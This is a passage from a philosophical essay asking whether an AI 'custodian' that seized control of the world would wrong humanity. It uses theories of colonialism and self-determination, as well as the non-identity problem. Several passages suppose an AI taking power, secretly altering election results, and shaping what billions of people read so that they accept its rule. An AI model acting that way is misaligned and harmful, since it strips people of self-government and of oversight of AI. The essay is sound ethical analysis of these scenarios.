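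But a right against outside rule need not give humanity any authority over its peoples. Koenig-Archibugi recounts that anticolonial leaders at the 1945 Pan-African Congress, including Kwame Nkrumah and Jomo Kenyatta, demanded independence for Black Africa while accepting that the world would one day unite in a federation. They saw no contradiction between governing themselves and belonging to a larger self-governing group. A federal constitution could reserve most decisions for smaller groups, although a small people would have to trust the majority to respect it.

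Schmitt worried about who would claim to act for humanity. He thought a state that fights in humanity's name takes over a universal idea and denies it to its enemy, and he warned that anyone who invokes humanity wants to cheat. He later joined the Nazi party, which makes him a poor authority on abuses of power, but colonial governments did describe their rule as a trust on behalf of civilization. The cultural critic Roshi Naidoo argues in *Strangers when we meet* that there is no neutral conception of humanity for everyone to belong to. Existing world institutions are not neutral either. The jurist Hans Kelsen, whom Koenig-Archibugi quotes, complained in 1946 that the Security Council veto placed the five permanent members above United Nations law.

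The custodian could also claim to speak for humanity, but knowing what people want would not make it their representative. If it could read everyone's messages and track their purchases, it might predict what most people wanted more accurately than any parliament. But on List and Koenig-Archibugi's account, a demos must be capable of democratic organization, and people whose wishes a ruler merely infers are not governing themselves.

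Humanity may not need a single representative. Terry Macdonald (2017), in *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'*, argues that democratic government requires both a demos and public power, meaning institutions that can carry out decisions. She prefers democratic control of many existing institutions, state and non-state, to a single global unit. This would make it harder for one government or movement to speak for everyone. On her account, people under custody would lack public power, because their annual world assembly could debate and vote but the custodian would hold the power to carry out its decisions.

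Le Bris, in *The legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration*, asks whether some body should represent mankind so that mankind can exercise its rights. The answer may depend on what that body is meant to do. A single Mauritian could protest against the loss of the Chagos islands but could not give them away. Similarly, anyone could object that AI custody violated a right they shared with the rest of humanity, even though nobody can now give up that right for everyone.

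### The answer on each conception of group rights

If rights protect choices, humanity as a whole probably has no right to govern itself now, because it has no procedure whose results count as its decision. The UN General Assembly is a possible exception, but it represents governments, and most of its resolutions do not bind them. Humanity could acquire the right by creating a suitable procedure. Until then, individuals and peoples might have a right to try to create one, and a custodian would violate that right by stopping them.

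Humanity's claim to the right is even weaker under the corporate conception if that conception requires a group to be an organized agent. Someone who bases rights on interests could defend the claim by saying that humanity is a continuing entity with an interest in its own future, as many people think a nation is. But humanity's long history does not by itself show that it has interests separate from those of its members. Margalit and Raz's account also requires a group to have a common culture that shapes much of its members' lives, and humanity does not have one.

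Humanity's case is strongest on the collective conception, especially in Peter Jones's loose form. Like the pedestrians who need safe walkways, humanity would need neither a common culture nor an organization to hold the right. Human beings already hold it jointly if their shared interest in keeping an outsider from deciding their common future is weighty enough to put others under a duty. It seems at least plausible that the interest is that weighty, although some people might prefer a competent custodian, and their interests count too. The right would be against outside rule in matters that affect all human beings, and would not entitle the rest of the world to run Kenya's schools.

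## Is rule by a benevolent outsider wrong in itself?

Until recently, philosophers wrote little about why colonialism is wrong, perhaps because the answer seemed obvious. Colonial powers murdered, tortured and enslaved people on an enormous scale. But Renzo (2019) points out in *Why Colonialism is Wrong* that murder and slavery are wrong wherever they happen, so these crimes don't establish that colonial rule is wrong in itself. He imagines a colonial power that commits none of them and governs as kindly as defenders of empire claimed real ones did. He thinks its subjects would still have a legitimate objection, just as a slave would against a kind master.

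No real colony was like this, so the argument is about an imaginary one. It still matters here because an AI custodian might be as harmless as colonial governors pretended to be.

### The case for a capable outsider

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, defended colonial rule as a kind of schooling. Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* quotes an 1859 essay in which he claimed that people he called barbarians would not keep to any rules, because their minds were "not capable of so great an effort". He concluded that foreign conquest would probably benefit them. In the sixteenth century, the theologian Francisco de Vitoria had already reported a similar argument, that Spanish princes might govern the American Indians so long as they could prove that this served the Indians' interest.

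Mill combined a factual claim, that some peoples cannot govern themselves, with a principle, that outsiders may rule such a people for its own improvement. The factual claim was false and insulting, but the principle could still apply to a ruler who really was more capable than its subjects. Mill, however, accepted despotism only as a stage that prepares a people to do without it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that even an all-seeing despot would be bad for people, because they would have no reason to think about their common affairs and would become passive. A custodian that trained people to govern themselves and then retired might meet his conditions, but one whose only goal was industrial output would have no reason to do either.

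The sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people can come to regard foreign rule as legitimate if it is fair and effective. An outsider sometimes finds it easier to be fair. From the end of the twelfth century, for example, the rival clans of Genoa brought in a podestà, a paid governor from another city, because no clan trusted a governor from any other. An AI system with no relatives, party or home town might be an acceptable referee for similar reasons. But the Genoese hired their podestà for a limited term and could refuse to hire another, so he was only their delegate. Hechter's argument also concerns what people accept, and people can accept a ruler who wrongs them. Their acceptance is even weaker evidence that the rule is just if the ruler controls most of what they read.

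### An association nobody offered on equal terms

Ypi thinks benign colonial rule is wrong, and she tries to explain why without appealing to nationality or land. She distrusts arguments from land because defenders of colonialism used them so effectively. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, for instance, argued that North America's inhabitants "rather ranged through than inhabited" the continent, so crowded nations could lawfully settle part of it. In Ypi's view, colonialism is wrong because it creates and maintains a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms.

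The terms can be unequal in how the association begins or in how it works afterward. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, under which Britain took control of New Zealand, is an example of an unequal beginning. In the English text, the Maori chiefs gave up all rights of sovereignty, but in the Maori text they gave up the government of their land and kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is very close to what we would now call sovereignty. A colonial power could also begin by force and then set up fair institutions. Ypi thinks this would still be wrong, and compares it to a forced marriage. Suppose your parents make you marry a tyrannical drunk, then later end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, kinder and better looking. You still had no say in whom you married, even though the second husband is better.

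AI custody is fairly clearly wrong on Ypi's account, because the system did not ask people's permission and no human being has an equal share in its decisions.

The main objection comes from Laura Valentini. As Renzo summarizes it, the people of Algeria never consented to French rule, but neither did most French citizens. If colonialism were wrong because it ruled people without their consent, ordinary governments would commit the same wrong. Valentini accepts the intuition that there is always a distinctive wrong in how colonialism comes about as plausible. But she thinks nobody has given a convincing account of that wrong, so she attributes the wrongness of colonialism to the crimes that colonial powers typically committed. Her view implies that an AI custodian that committed no such crimes would not wrong anyone simply by having taken power.

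Ypi answers that citizens are more like children in a family than like a bride in a forced marriage. Children don't choose their parents, but they grow up to share in running the household. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, replies that many states have never given all their citizens an equal share, while a colonial power could give its new subjects one immediately. When the United States took over Hawaii, it could have made Hawaii a state at once and given everyone there full citizenship. Ypi herself says Martinique and Guadeloupe suffer no colonial injustice today, because their people are French citizens with full political rights. Weltman concludes that the only wrong left in a perfectly fair colony is the use of force to create it. He thinks this amounts to saying that colonialism violates a right to political self-determination, which is what needed explaining.

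Renzo suggests a better version of Ypi's idea. Most French people support French institutions even though nobody asked them to consent. Most Algerians rejected French rule, so France ruled Algeria against its people's will. He still finds this version too broad, because it fits Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 equally well, and nobody he has read calls that colonialism. This hardly matters for the argument about AI, because custody is still a wrong if it resembles a forcible annexation more than a colony.

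### Being able to affirm the institutions

Stilz compares three explanations of why decolonization was morally required. Colonial powers may have governed their subjects unjustly, denied them democratic representation, or imposed institutions that their subjects could not affirm. She prefers the third explanation because it best reflects people's interest in being "makers" and not just "takers".

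In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), Anna Stilz says that a legitimate state has to represent its subjects' shared political will, by which she means a widespread intention to associate together and to support common institutions. People with such a will can disagree about nearly every law without being alienated, because they can see the state as an institution they accept and not as a hostile power. She thinks theories based only on the quality of government cannot explain why a just state should stay inside its borders. If good government were enough, a state could acquire more territory just by governing it well. In her book *Territorial Sovereignty*, she says that Denmark may stay independent of Sweden even if the two countries have indistinguishable laws and values.

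Under AI custody, anyone who resented the system would be alienated from the institution that made the most important decisions about the world. But if the system governed kindly and well, most people might stop resenting it, and children who grew up under it might affirm it as sincerely as most Danes affirm their own state. Stilz's account would then seem to imply that the wrong had disappeared, even though people still could not remove the custodian.

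One way to resist this is to ask how people came to affirm their rulers. In the late nineteenth century France gave full citizenship to some of its African subjects, the *assimilés*, on condition that they converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. Renzo argues that their votes did little for their people's self-determination, because France had shaped the voters in its own image, partly through mental and physical abuse. He also quotes Frantz Fanon's description of a detention center in French Algeria, where prisoners had to shout slogans against the independence movement for hours and then declare that they were French. An AI custodian would not need violence if it could choose what billions of people saw every day, and any affirmation it produced this way should count for very little. It would be hard to tell when this had happened, though, because ordinary governments also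 use schools to teach children to love their country, and most of us do not conclude that their later loyalty is worthless.

### Which people form the "self"?

Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, argues that theories like Stilz's depend on something they try to do without. Kant thought that people who cannot avoid living side by side must enter a common legal order to settle their disputes over property and other rights. A well-run empire could provide such an order. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who follows Kant here, replies that an empire would not do so respectfully, because the people in the disputes may have their own perspective on how to resolve them. Miller finds this mysterious, and asks what perspective people share just because they live near each other. It is also unclear why a local majority that dominates a minority after independence would be more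 respectful than the imperial rule it replaced.

Giving colonized people a vote does not remove the difficulty. Ireland had 105 of the 707 seats in the British parliament in 1918. The Irish were outnumbered, but so were the voters of any English region, such as Yorkshire, which few people consider a colony. Miller thinks the difference is that the Irish had their own political identity, which they could not express through a shared parliament. He thinks such identities consist of much more than political values, and include language, shared history, symbols and sometimes religion. He concludes that anyone who wants to condemn benign colonial rule has to make some concessions to nationalism.

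Some of this criticism is weaker against a claim made for all of humanity. Miller asks why Mozambicans should form one group and the Portuguese another, but such a claim doesn't have to divide people into groups. He also worries that if people can reject a state simply because they no longer affirm it, any disaffected region could break away. But a right that people hold only against a ruler outside humanity would not allow a region such as Yorkshire to secede from a human state.

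Miller's own explanation is harder to extend to humanity as a whole. If outside rule is wrong because the people ruled share an identity, AI custody would wrong the Irish and the Portuguese as nations, but it might not wrong humanity, which lacks a common culture.

Kant's premise might also imply that people have a duty to enter a common legal order with AI systems, if those systems were agents with claims of their own and people could not avoid living alongside them. That duty would not put either side in charge, however, and if Ypi is right, the terms of the order would have to be equal.

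### Decisions that are no longer one's own

Renzo's account relies on comparing a community to a person. Someone in a coma cannot act at all, while someone under hypnosis can open a safe, but the hypnotist is the author of that act. Renzo thinks a self-governing community must likewise meet two conditions. The agency condition is that its members act as a group, by voting, paying taxes and supporting common institutions, knowing that they are doing this together. The authorship condition is that the group's decisions come from its members and nobody else.

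Renzo compares forcible annexation to putting someone in a coma. The annexed community no longer exists as a separate agent, and its former members can act politically only as part of the country that took them over. A colony is more like a person under hypnosis. It keeps its own taxes and officials, and perhaps its own chiefs, but outsiders make its decisions or have a large part in making them. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders and said he wanted local people to take part in government. The system did not work as he hoped, but Renzo argues that it would have wronged Tanganyikans even if it had, because the laws would still have partly expressed Britain's will.

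Renzo thinks a threat is different. If a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe, you act under terrible pressure, but opening the safe is still your decision. A small country that signs a trade agreement because foreign gunboats are in its harbor has also made its own choice, though a coerced one. Renzo also says an outsider who controls a country by bribing ministers or tampering with elections is not quite a colonial power. A colonial power claims the right to decide, so its subjects cannot even demand an apology when it overrules them.

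Local government under an AI veto would resemble Cameron's system, because the AI would be a joint author of every law it let through. An AI that secretly altered election results would fall outside Renzo's definition of colonialism, but it would still prevent people from governing themselves.

On this account, a custodian might also wrong people who already lived under a dictator. If a second hypnotist takes you over from the first, he wrongs you too, even though you had already lost control of yourself. Renzo still distinguishes dictatorship from colonial rule, because a dictator's decisions come from inside the community, but he concedes that the victims may not care about the difference.

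It is less clear that a custodian could take over humanity as a whole in this way, because humanity has hardly any common institutions to hijack. If the custodian set up an annual world assembly, it might turn humanity into a group agent for the first time while denying it authorship of its decisions. Before that, the wrong would be more like preventing a group agent from forming than controlling one that already exists. Renzo leaves room for this kind of wrong when he says that people under a regime too brutal for them to act together at all may still have a right to form a self-governing community.

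Renzo's account also makes the humanity-wide claim harder to defend. He bases the wrong on people's commitment to making decisions together, and says that French citizens without this commitment would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism if someone colonized France. Many people feel committed to governing a country with their fellow citizens, but far fewer have ever thought about governing the world with everyone else. Custody might therefore wrong most people as citizens of their own countries, but only a small minority as members of humanity. A defender of the claim could reply that people have an interest in deciding their future whether or not they have noticed it, but this would mean giving up the voluntary element that Renzo stresses.

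### Cosmopolitans who accept benign colonialism

Weltman argues that colonialism is not wrong in itself. He is a cosmopolitan, meaning he thinks moral concern does not stop at borders, and he attributes similar conclusions to Charles Beitz and Valentini. He argues that colonialism was a disaster because of its effects, such as genocide, famine and lasting inequality between countries. These effects were so terrible that a cosmopolitan can condemn every actual colonial project without any further principle.

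To illustrate the remaining possibility, Weltman imagines that a group of Afghans starving in a famine claims part of Colorado to grow food, and sets up a peaceful democratic government that respects everyone's rights. He thinks the Coloradans living there might not have the sort of complaint that colonial subjects had against empires. But the case is very different from AI custody, because the Coloradans can vote, stand for office and win the next election, while people under custody have no share in the power that overrules them.

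Weltman also points out that anticolonial movements often complained about the results of colonial rule. India's 1930 declaration of *Purna Swaraj*, or complete self-rule, accused Britain of exploiting the masses and ruining the country economically and culturally. But this is mixed evidence, because the sentence he quotes also accuses Britain of depriving Indians of their freedom, and treats this as a separate wrong.

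Weltman's stronger argument is that anyone who says colonialism is always wrong must accept a very strong right to self-determination. Such a right would also let states turn away most immigrants, let them refuse to share their wealth with poorer countries, and let rich regions secede to avoid paying taxes. Cosmopolitans find these results unacceptable, so Weltman thinks they should reject such a right.

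This argument is much weaker when applied to humanity as a whole. A right held by all human beings against a nonhuman ruler gives no state a reason to close its borders and no region a reason to keep its money. A cosmopolitan could therefore reject a strong right for Portugal and still accept one for humanity. But if some AI systems had moral claims, humanity could use its right to exclude them or deny them a fair share of resources, much as nationalists now use theirs against foreigners.

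Weltman's opponents rely heavily on intuition. He quotes the political philosopher Margaret Moore, who says that the injustice of colonialism, like that of slavery, is one of the fixed points from which we build moral theories. Weltman replies that actual colonies were so horrible that our feelings about them probably affect how we judge an imaginary harmless one. A century of films about murderous robots may similarly have made people's reactions to AI custody unreliable. But one could defend an imaginary kind slave owner in the same way, since our feelings about real slavery also affect how we judge him, and few people would conclude that owning someone is not wrong in itself.

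For Weltman, then, whether AI custody is wrong would depend on its results, and these can include its effect on self-government. If taking part in common decisions makes people's lives better, a custodian that ends this does some harm, though a large enough gain in health or safety could outweigh the harm.

### What changes when the ruler is a machine?

Unlike Britain, an AI system may not have a political community of its own. Renzo defines colonial rule as control by another political community, while Weltman defines it as control by a political agent or group. A single system that pursues industrial output has no citizens and holds no elections, so custody may not count as colonialism in Renzo's sense. It would still be harmful, because people under custody would have no more say over their laws than Tanganyikans had under British rule.

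However, it would change the available remedies. Martinique sends representatives to the French parliament, which is why Ypi thinks its people now have equal terms. The custodian would have no parliament for human beings to join. An empire's home population can also turn against the empire, as when French voters approved Algerian independence in a 1962 referendum. A custodian with no public of its own would not face that pressure.

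The lack of a community might make custody easier to bear in one respect. Colonial rule was humiliating partly because one group of people claimed to be fit to rule another. Under AI custody, no group of people would rule another, and a Kenyan farmer might prefer an impartial machine to a distant great power.

The custodian's superiority might also be real. Miller cites Christopher Wellman's view that colonization is an affront because it tells people that they cannot govern themselves properly. Saying so may not be an affront when it is true, particularly if the speaker is a machine that has no contempt for anyone. But acting on the truth can still be wrong. A doctor who knows that her adult patient is making a foolish choice about surgery may tell him so, but she may not operate on him against his will.

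Most accounts that condemn colonial rule do not assume that the ruler is incompetent. Ypi's second husband is better than the first, and a hypnotist who chose wiser careers for his subjects than they would have chosen would still be living their lives for them. Mill's defense of colonial rule, by contrast, depends on who is more capable, so it would be stronger if the custodian were more capable than the people it ruled. If the critics are right about colonies, a custodian's talent does not by itself give it a right to rule.

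It may still affect what people should do, all things considered. Stilz says in the interview that a minority's claim to self-determination can be outweighed if granting it would lead to civil war or widespread violations of human rights. The group keeps its claim but has to wait until granting it is safer. By the same reasoning, AI custody could be wrong in itself and still be better than a catastrophe that people would otherwise bring on themselves. Anyone who defended custody on these grounds would have to show that the danger was real and that nothing less would prevent it.

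### Does humanity govern itself well enough?

Renzo says that outsiders must respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just. Stilz likewise requires a state to protect basic rights, including security, subsistence and the core of personal freedom, and to respect the same rights of outsiders. A critic could say that humanity fails this test, because human beings have enslaved one another for thousands of years and killed tens of millions of people in the two world wars.

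A group can meet a basic standard and still behave badly. Stilz thinks legitimate states have a right to do wrong, meaning it can be wrong to interfere with them even when they act wrongly. The idea comes from an article by Waldron about individuals. A lottery winner, for instance, may have a right to spend all his money on champagne even if he ought to give some of it away. Stilz considers it unjust for a state to turn away harmless immigrants, but her view seems to give a legitimate state the right to do so.

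*Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) rejects most of this. The essay accepts that outsiders should not interfere when someone does something permissible that reflects badly on his character. But it denies that anyone has a right to violate other people's rights, and argues that the value of collective self-determination does not make states an exception. Even if it did, the essay adds, the exception would cover only wrongs a state does to its own citizens, not wrongs it does to outsiders.

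That last distinction leads to strange results when applied to humanity. A country that invades another wrongs outsiders, but both countries belong to humanity, so for humanity the war is an internal matter. If self-determination protected a group's injustices against its own members, humanity could claim protection for nearly every atrocity in its history. This cannot be right, because the people in a bombed city have no less claim to be rescued just because the bombers are human too. The essay's view that self-determination does not protect serious violations of rights at any level seems better. On that view, an AI system would not wrong humanity by stopping a genocide.

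Nonhuman animals are outsiders in a clearer sense, since they have no part in human decisions. People kill tens of billions of farmed land animals every year. If animals have rights that this killing violates, humanity has no right to continue it, and an outsider could have a strong case for closing factory farms. Many people deny that animals have such rights, but a defender of humanity's self-government cannot assume this without argument.

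Intervening to stop a wrong is much more limited than ruling the wrongdoer, though. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, largely for its own security, and ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killing. One can be glad of that and still think Vietnam had no right to keep its army there for another ten years. According to Weltman, Stilz would allow an outside power with a just cause for invading to enforce order temporarily, using only necessary and proportionate force, until the people could set up a decent government of their own. Weltman objects that she has then given up the claim that colonialism is always wrong, because colonial powers also said they would leave when their subjects were ready. He is right that her position allows some outside rule, but that rule must be temporary, and an AI system with an unlimited goal would have no reason to give up control.

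The record of human cruelty might therefore justify an AI system that prevented wars and otherwise left people alone, but not one that also decided whether they could live on Mars, since forbidding them to go there would not rescue anyone. Humanity as a whole may not even be able to pass or fail a test of reasonable justice, because it has no common government to judge. An outsider might have good grounds to remove the worst governments on Earth, but those grounds would not extend to taking over a reasonably just country such as Portugal.

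Colonial rulers also justified their rule by pointing to their subjects' cruelty. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule of the Congo as a campaign against slave traders, who did operate there. His agents then took hostages and murdered people to force the Congolese to collect rubber. The people who had needed protection from slavery lost what self-government they had, along with those who had enslaved them. An AI custodian that took charge of all humanity because of its crimes would also take self-government from the victims of those crimes, even if it treated them far better than Leopold treated the Congolese.

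## Is the collective loss a wrong beyond those done to individuals?

Each victim of human cruelty could object to the custodian on their own behalf, because it would have taken away whatever say they had. Everyone else on Earth could do the same, making eight billion individual complaints. Custody is a distinct wrong to humanity only if it involves some wrong that those complaints, taken together, don't cover.

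### Two worlds with the same policies

Imagine two worlds with eight billion people each. In the first, everyone votes for a world parliament, which controls the armies, sets energy policy and has decided to settle Mars. In the second, an AI custodian makes these decisions, and it happens to make exactly the same ones. Taxes, hospitals, incomes and private freedoms are identical. (The first world is not ours, which has no such parliament, so the change from our world to custody would be smaller.)

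For the comparison to be fair, people in the second world must also know who rules them, or they would have a further complaint about deception. They must be as content as people in the first world. And the two worlds' policies must continue to match, because otherwise the second world might be riskier.

Someone who cares only about results will have no reason to prefer either of the two worlds. Stilz compares a citizen with a tourist to explain why others might disagree. If Argentina annexed Brazil, a tourist in Brazil would have no reason to mind, since she could respect other people's property by following either country's laws. A Brazilian who valued running the country with other Brazilians would mind, even if Argentine law were just as good.

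This comparison doesn't show whether the complaint belongs to the group or only to its individual members. Nobody in the second world has a vote on the largest questions, and perhaps that is all anyone there is complaining about. A better test would give every individual a vote and take away only the group's say.

Stilz imagines such a case, in which France overthrew Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same rights as every French citizen. Before the annexation, France held a single referendum across both countries, and a majority, nearly all of them French, approved it. Every Libyan had a vote, both on the annexation and afterward. Stilz thinks the annexation would still be objectionable, because Libya never had a separate say. She concludes that the group's claim does not reduce to individual rights to vote, since a right to vote does not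 specify which group you should be voting in.

In an AI version of this case, the custodian could make 80 billion copies of itself and give one vote to each copy and each human being. Everyone would have an equal vote, but the copies would all vote the same way, so people would lose whenever they disagreed with them. If people still have a complaint, it can't be about unequal votes. By Stilz's reasoning, it is that humanity has no separate say.

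An obvious reply is that the copies are really one voter with 80 billion ballots, and that stuffing a ballot box wrongs each honest voter individually. This seems right if the copies share one set of goals. The reply would not work if the 80 billion AI systems had different opinions and interests of their own, but then it is less clear that outvoting people is wrong at all. Bales thinks that AI systems with moral status might justly have more influence than people if there were more of them. So humanity's complaint looks weaker in the case that best separates it from the complaints of individuals.

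### One part in eight billion

If eight billion people shared control over the world equally, each would hold one eight-billionth of it. Under custody, each person therefore loses almost no control, although humanity as a whole loses all of it.

Some people take this to show that the real victim is humanity, because no individual loses enough to account for such an enormous loss. Others conclude that if no human being loses anything worth noticing, little of value has gone, because there is nobody else to miss it.

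Both arguments are hasty. Eight billion shares of one part in eight billion add up to the whole, so the small losses could account for the large one. A thief who took one cent from everyone on Earth would have $80 million. That would be a serious crime even if nobody missed the cent, but we would not say the thief had also robbed humanity as a separate victim.

Control differs from money, however, because taking it from some people increases the shares of the rest. If the thief robs only half the world, he gets $40 million and the other half keep what they had. If a government takes the vote from half the world, the other half control everything, and each of their shares doubles to one in four billion. Humans still have all the control between them, even if the government goes on to disenfranchise everyone except the human emperor of the earlier examples. Almost everyone has then lost their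 share, but humanity has not lost control to an outsider.

If an AI system then replaces the emperor and governs exactly as he did, only one person loses power, yet humanity passes from human to nonhuman rule. So whatever humanity loses to an outsider is not just the sum of the shares of power its members lose. This supports the case for a distinct loss, but it also raises doubt about how much that loss matters, because many of the emperor's subjects would probably feel that little had changed. They might have hoped to overthrow or outlive him, but those are hopes of a share of power for themselves and their children.

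An equal share is also only a rough measure of one person's power. Another measure is the chance of casting the deciding vote. If the other eight billion voters tossed coins to choose between two options, the chance of an exact tie would be about √(2/πn), where n is the number of voters. That is roughly 1 in 112,000, far higher than one in eight billion. But if each voter had a 51 percent chance of choosing the first option, the chance of a tie would have about 695,000 zeros after the decimal point. In practice, a single vote would almost never change the result.

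This is already true of countries. Stilz points out that a Libyan would vote alongside about 6 million others in an independent Libya and about 72 million in a combined state, and that one person's power over the result would be tiny in both. If self-government mattered only because it let individuals change results, Libyans would have little reason to care which state they lived in.

A tiny share of political influence can still matter to the person who has it. *Having Enough of a Say* argues that such influence is a positional good, meaning its value to you depends on how much other people have. One part in eight billion is very little, but if nobody has more, nobody rules you. If the custodian has all the influence, you go from being an equal to being a subject. That could be a grave loss for each person, even if there is no separate loss to humanity.

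### The parents and the dean

Renzo argues that people have an interest in making some decisions together, apart from their interest in getting what they want. In his example, he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do what he prefers. Renzo thinks the outsider still wrongs him, because he wanted the decision to be the family's and not simply his own. Similarly, Stilz says that if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, she would feel disrespected even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted.

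The father in Renzo's example got the result he wanted, so he has no complaint about it. The example therefore gives good reason to think that deciding together can matter to people independently of what they decide. It also explains how someone in the second matched world could agree with all the custodian's policies and still object to its rule.

Renzo's example of his family does not prove that the family has a complaint separate from the parents'. Valentini asked whether colonialism wrongs a political community or its individual members, and Renzo answers "both". But he adds that the wrong to the community reduces to the wrong to its members, just as the wrong to his family reduces to the wrong to him and his wife.

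Eight billion people are also very unlike a married couple, in which each parent has half the say and the two can talk until they agree. Stilz does not think the size of the group destroys the interest. No citizen can create a state alone, but many citizens can, and they can regard it as something they made together. On this view the interest does not depend on having a large share, just as a villager who laid only a few stones of the village church can still call it "ours".

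But some people may lack this interest. Albert Einstein reportedly said that his allegiance to a state was a business matter, rather like his dealings with a life insurance company. Stilz says an equally just colonial government would have made no difference to him, and accepts that objections to benign imperial rule would be much weaker if most people were like him. She doubts that they are, and predicts that most citizens would strongly protest even a benevolent annexation. People do not have to be active or well informed to care. Stilz can't name all the deans at her own university, but she would be upset if it merged with another, even if her job stayed the same.

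Similarly, once a machine had taken over, people might find that governing the world together mattered to them. This is a guess, and widespread protest would not confirm it, because the protesters might fear what the machine would do next.

### Could individual complaints explain everything?

The simplest way to reduce the collective loss to wrongs against individuals is to treat custody as violating each of eight billion people's right to take part in government. Annexed Libya is a problem for this view, because every Libyan there could take part in government. A defender could answer that each Libyan has a conditional right to govern Libya with other Libyans, like the right each Kenyan might have had under British rule. The defender could add that each human being has a similar right to decide humanity's future with other human beings.

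However, this answer requires us to know which groups a person has a right to govern with, and we can't work that out from the idea of an equal vote alone. The individual right explains the complaint only if we already think that Libya, or humanity, is a group that should make its own decisions.

Another way to explain the collective loss as a wrong to individuals is to argue that custody makes each of them a subordinate. Among the defenders of democracy whom Stilz discusses, Charles Beitz thinks that excluding people from the vote expresses a belief that their opinions deserve less attention and respect. Thomas Christiano thinks that people whose opinions count for nothing can reasonably suspect that their interests do too. Under custody, people might be more equal to one another than they are today, but they would all rank below the custodian.

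This reduction handles more cases than the first. If one mind controls all 80 billion copies, people are subject to that mind whether or not they can vote. The reduction also explains why losing a tiny share of control could matter so much to each person. Even a lone castaway could make this complaint, as with the complaint about a master's whim, so it does not seem to depend on humanity being a group.

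It is less clear that a machine can subordinate anyone in the relevant sense. Beitz and Christiano are concerned with what exclusion conveys to people about their standing, and exclusion by a system with no opinion of anyone's worth may convey nothing. We don't usually feel inferior to a river that floods our fields, although we have to arrange our lives around it. If the custodian is more like a river than a lord, this reduction cannot replace the collective wrong with an individual one. But the comparison seems strained because the custodian, unlike a river, makes plans and overrules people's decisions.

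The loss might also remain after the superior is gone. Suppose the custodian sets civilization's course for the next thousand years, builds unstoppable machines to keep it on that course, and then switches itself off. People born a century later live under no ruler, but they still can't decide to close the factories or leave for Mars. If they have a complaint, it is hard to describe it as one about being anyone's inferior now. A defender of the reduction could say that they suffer from an old act of domination, or that they are simply unlucky, like people whose ancestors cut down all the trees.

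### Wellman's paradox

A more general puzzle underlies these attempts. Wellman (2003) asks why we have moral reasons to respect a group's self-determination if only individual persons have ultimate moral value. He considers explanations based on the value of groups themselves, on individual autonomy and on individual well-being, finds none of them fully adequate, and calls the result the paradox of group autonomy.

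People are equally well off in both of the matched worlds, so well-being gives no reason to prefer human rule. *The Paradox of Group Autonomy* sets out a familiar argument for letting individuals run their own lives: each person is likely to know the most about her own welfare, care the most about it and be best placed to promote it. Applied to humanity, this argument is strong against a careless ruler. But a custodian might know more than people do about what would benefit them and be better able to provide it. People would still care more about their own welfare than a misaligned system would, which would matter a great deal in practice but makes no difference here because we have assumed identical results.

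Explaining the loss in terms of individual autonomy raises a different problem. A woman who helps to elect a world parliament does not gain control of her own life by doing so. If her side loses, she has to live with what others chose, and if it wins, the result would almost certainly have been the same without her vote. Her private freedoms are the same in both of the matched worlds. It is therefore puzzling how humanity could be meaningfully more autonomous in the first world when its members hardly seem to be.

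The remaining option is that groups matter in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Miodrag Jovanović, who thinks groups such as nations can have value independent of what they contribute to their members' well-being. We often talk as if groups had a good of their own. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, mentions coaches who try to help their teams, and a philosopher who asked what is good for philosophy as a discipline and not for individual philosophers. But we can talk this way and still think a discipline matters only because of the people who pursue it or learn from it. A group has no feelings apart from its members' feelings. Anyone who says humanity's self-rule matters even when it does nothing for any human being has to explain why we should care.

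Renzo's account could soften the paradox. He thinks personal autonomy includes an interest in shaping our lives together with people we have a valuable relationship with, as well as an interest in acting alone. If so, the woman who votes has a stake in the parliament whether or not her vote changes the result. Self-government would then matter because of what it does for each person, so we don't need to treat humanity as valuable in itself. This account fits married couples very well and many nations fairly well. Whether it fits humanity depends on whether being fellow human beings is, or could become, the right kind of relationship.

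### People born under custody

The complaints considered so far are those of people who lost control. But if AI control lasted, nearly everyone who lived under it would have been born into it, and many of them would not have existed otherwise.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem starts from the fact that small changes in events can change who is born. If your parents had never met, or had conceived a child a month later, somebody else would exist instead of you. An AI takeover would change where people lived, what jobs they did and whom they met, so after a few generations probably nobody alive would have existed without it. Suppose a takeover happens in 2050, and a woman born in 2150 has a good life. Without the takeover she would not have existed, let alone had a freer life, so it seems that the takeover did not make her worse off.

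It does much less to excuse the custodian's continuing rule. A child born into slavery may exist only because slave traders sold her parents to the same plantation, where they met, but nobody thinks this gives her owner a right to keep her. She already exists by the time she can complain, and freeing her would not undo her birth. Similarly, the custodian could step down in 2180 without making the woman disappear. And even if its rule did not leave her worse off, it could still wrong her, just as a stranger who naps in someone else's bed wrongs the owner even if the nap does no harm.

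The takeover itself is a harder case. By 2180 the people who lived through it would probably all be dead, and on the collective conception they jointly held the right when the custodian violated it. Someone alive in 2180 can object that the custodian is denying her and her contemporaries self-government. But she can't so easily demand redress for the takeover, such as the return of metals the custodian has mined since 2050, by arguing that it left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. She might say that she has inherited the claims of the dead, as people sometimes inherit debts owed to their grandparents, but then the takeover would have wronged the dead rather than her.

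The corporate conception avoids this difficulty. If humanity is a single enduring entity, it existed before 2050 and would still have existed in 2180 without the takeover, whoever its members were by then. It can therefore be worse off than it would have been, even if none of its current members is. It could also demand redress in 2180 for a wrong it suffered in 2050, just as a company can sue over an old breach of contract after all its staff have changed.

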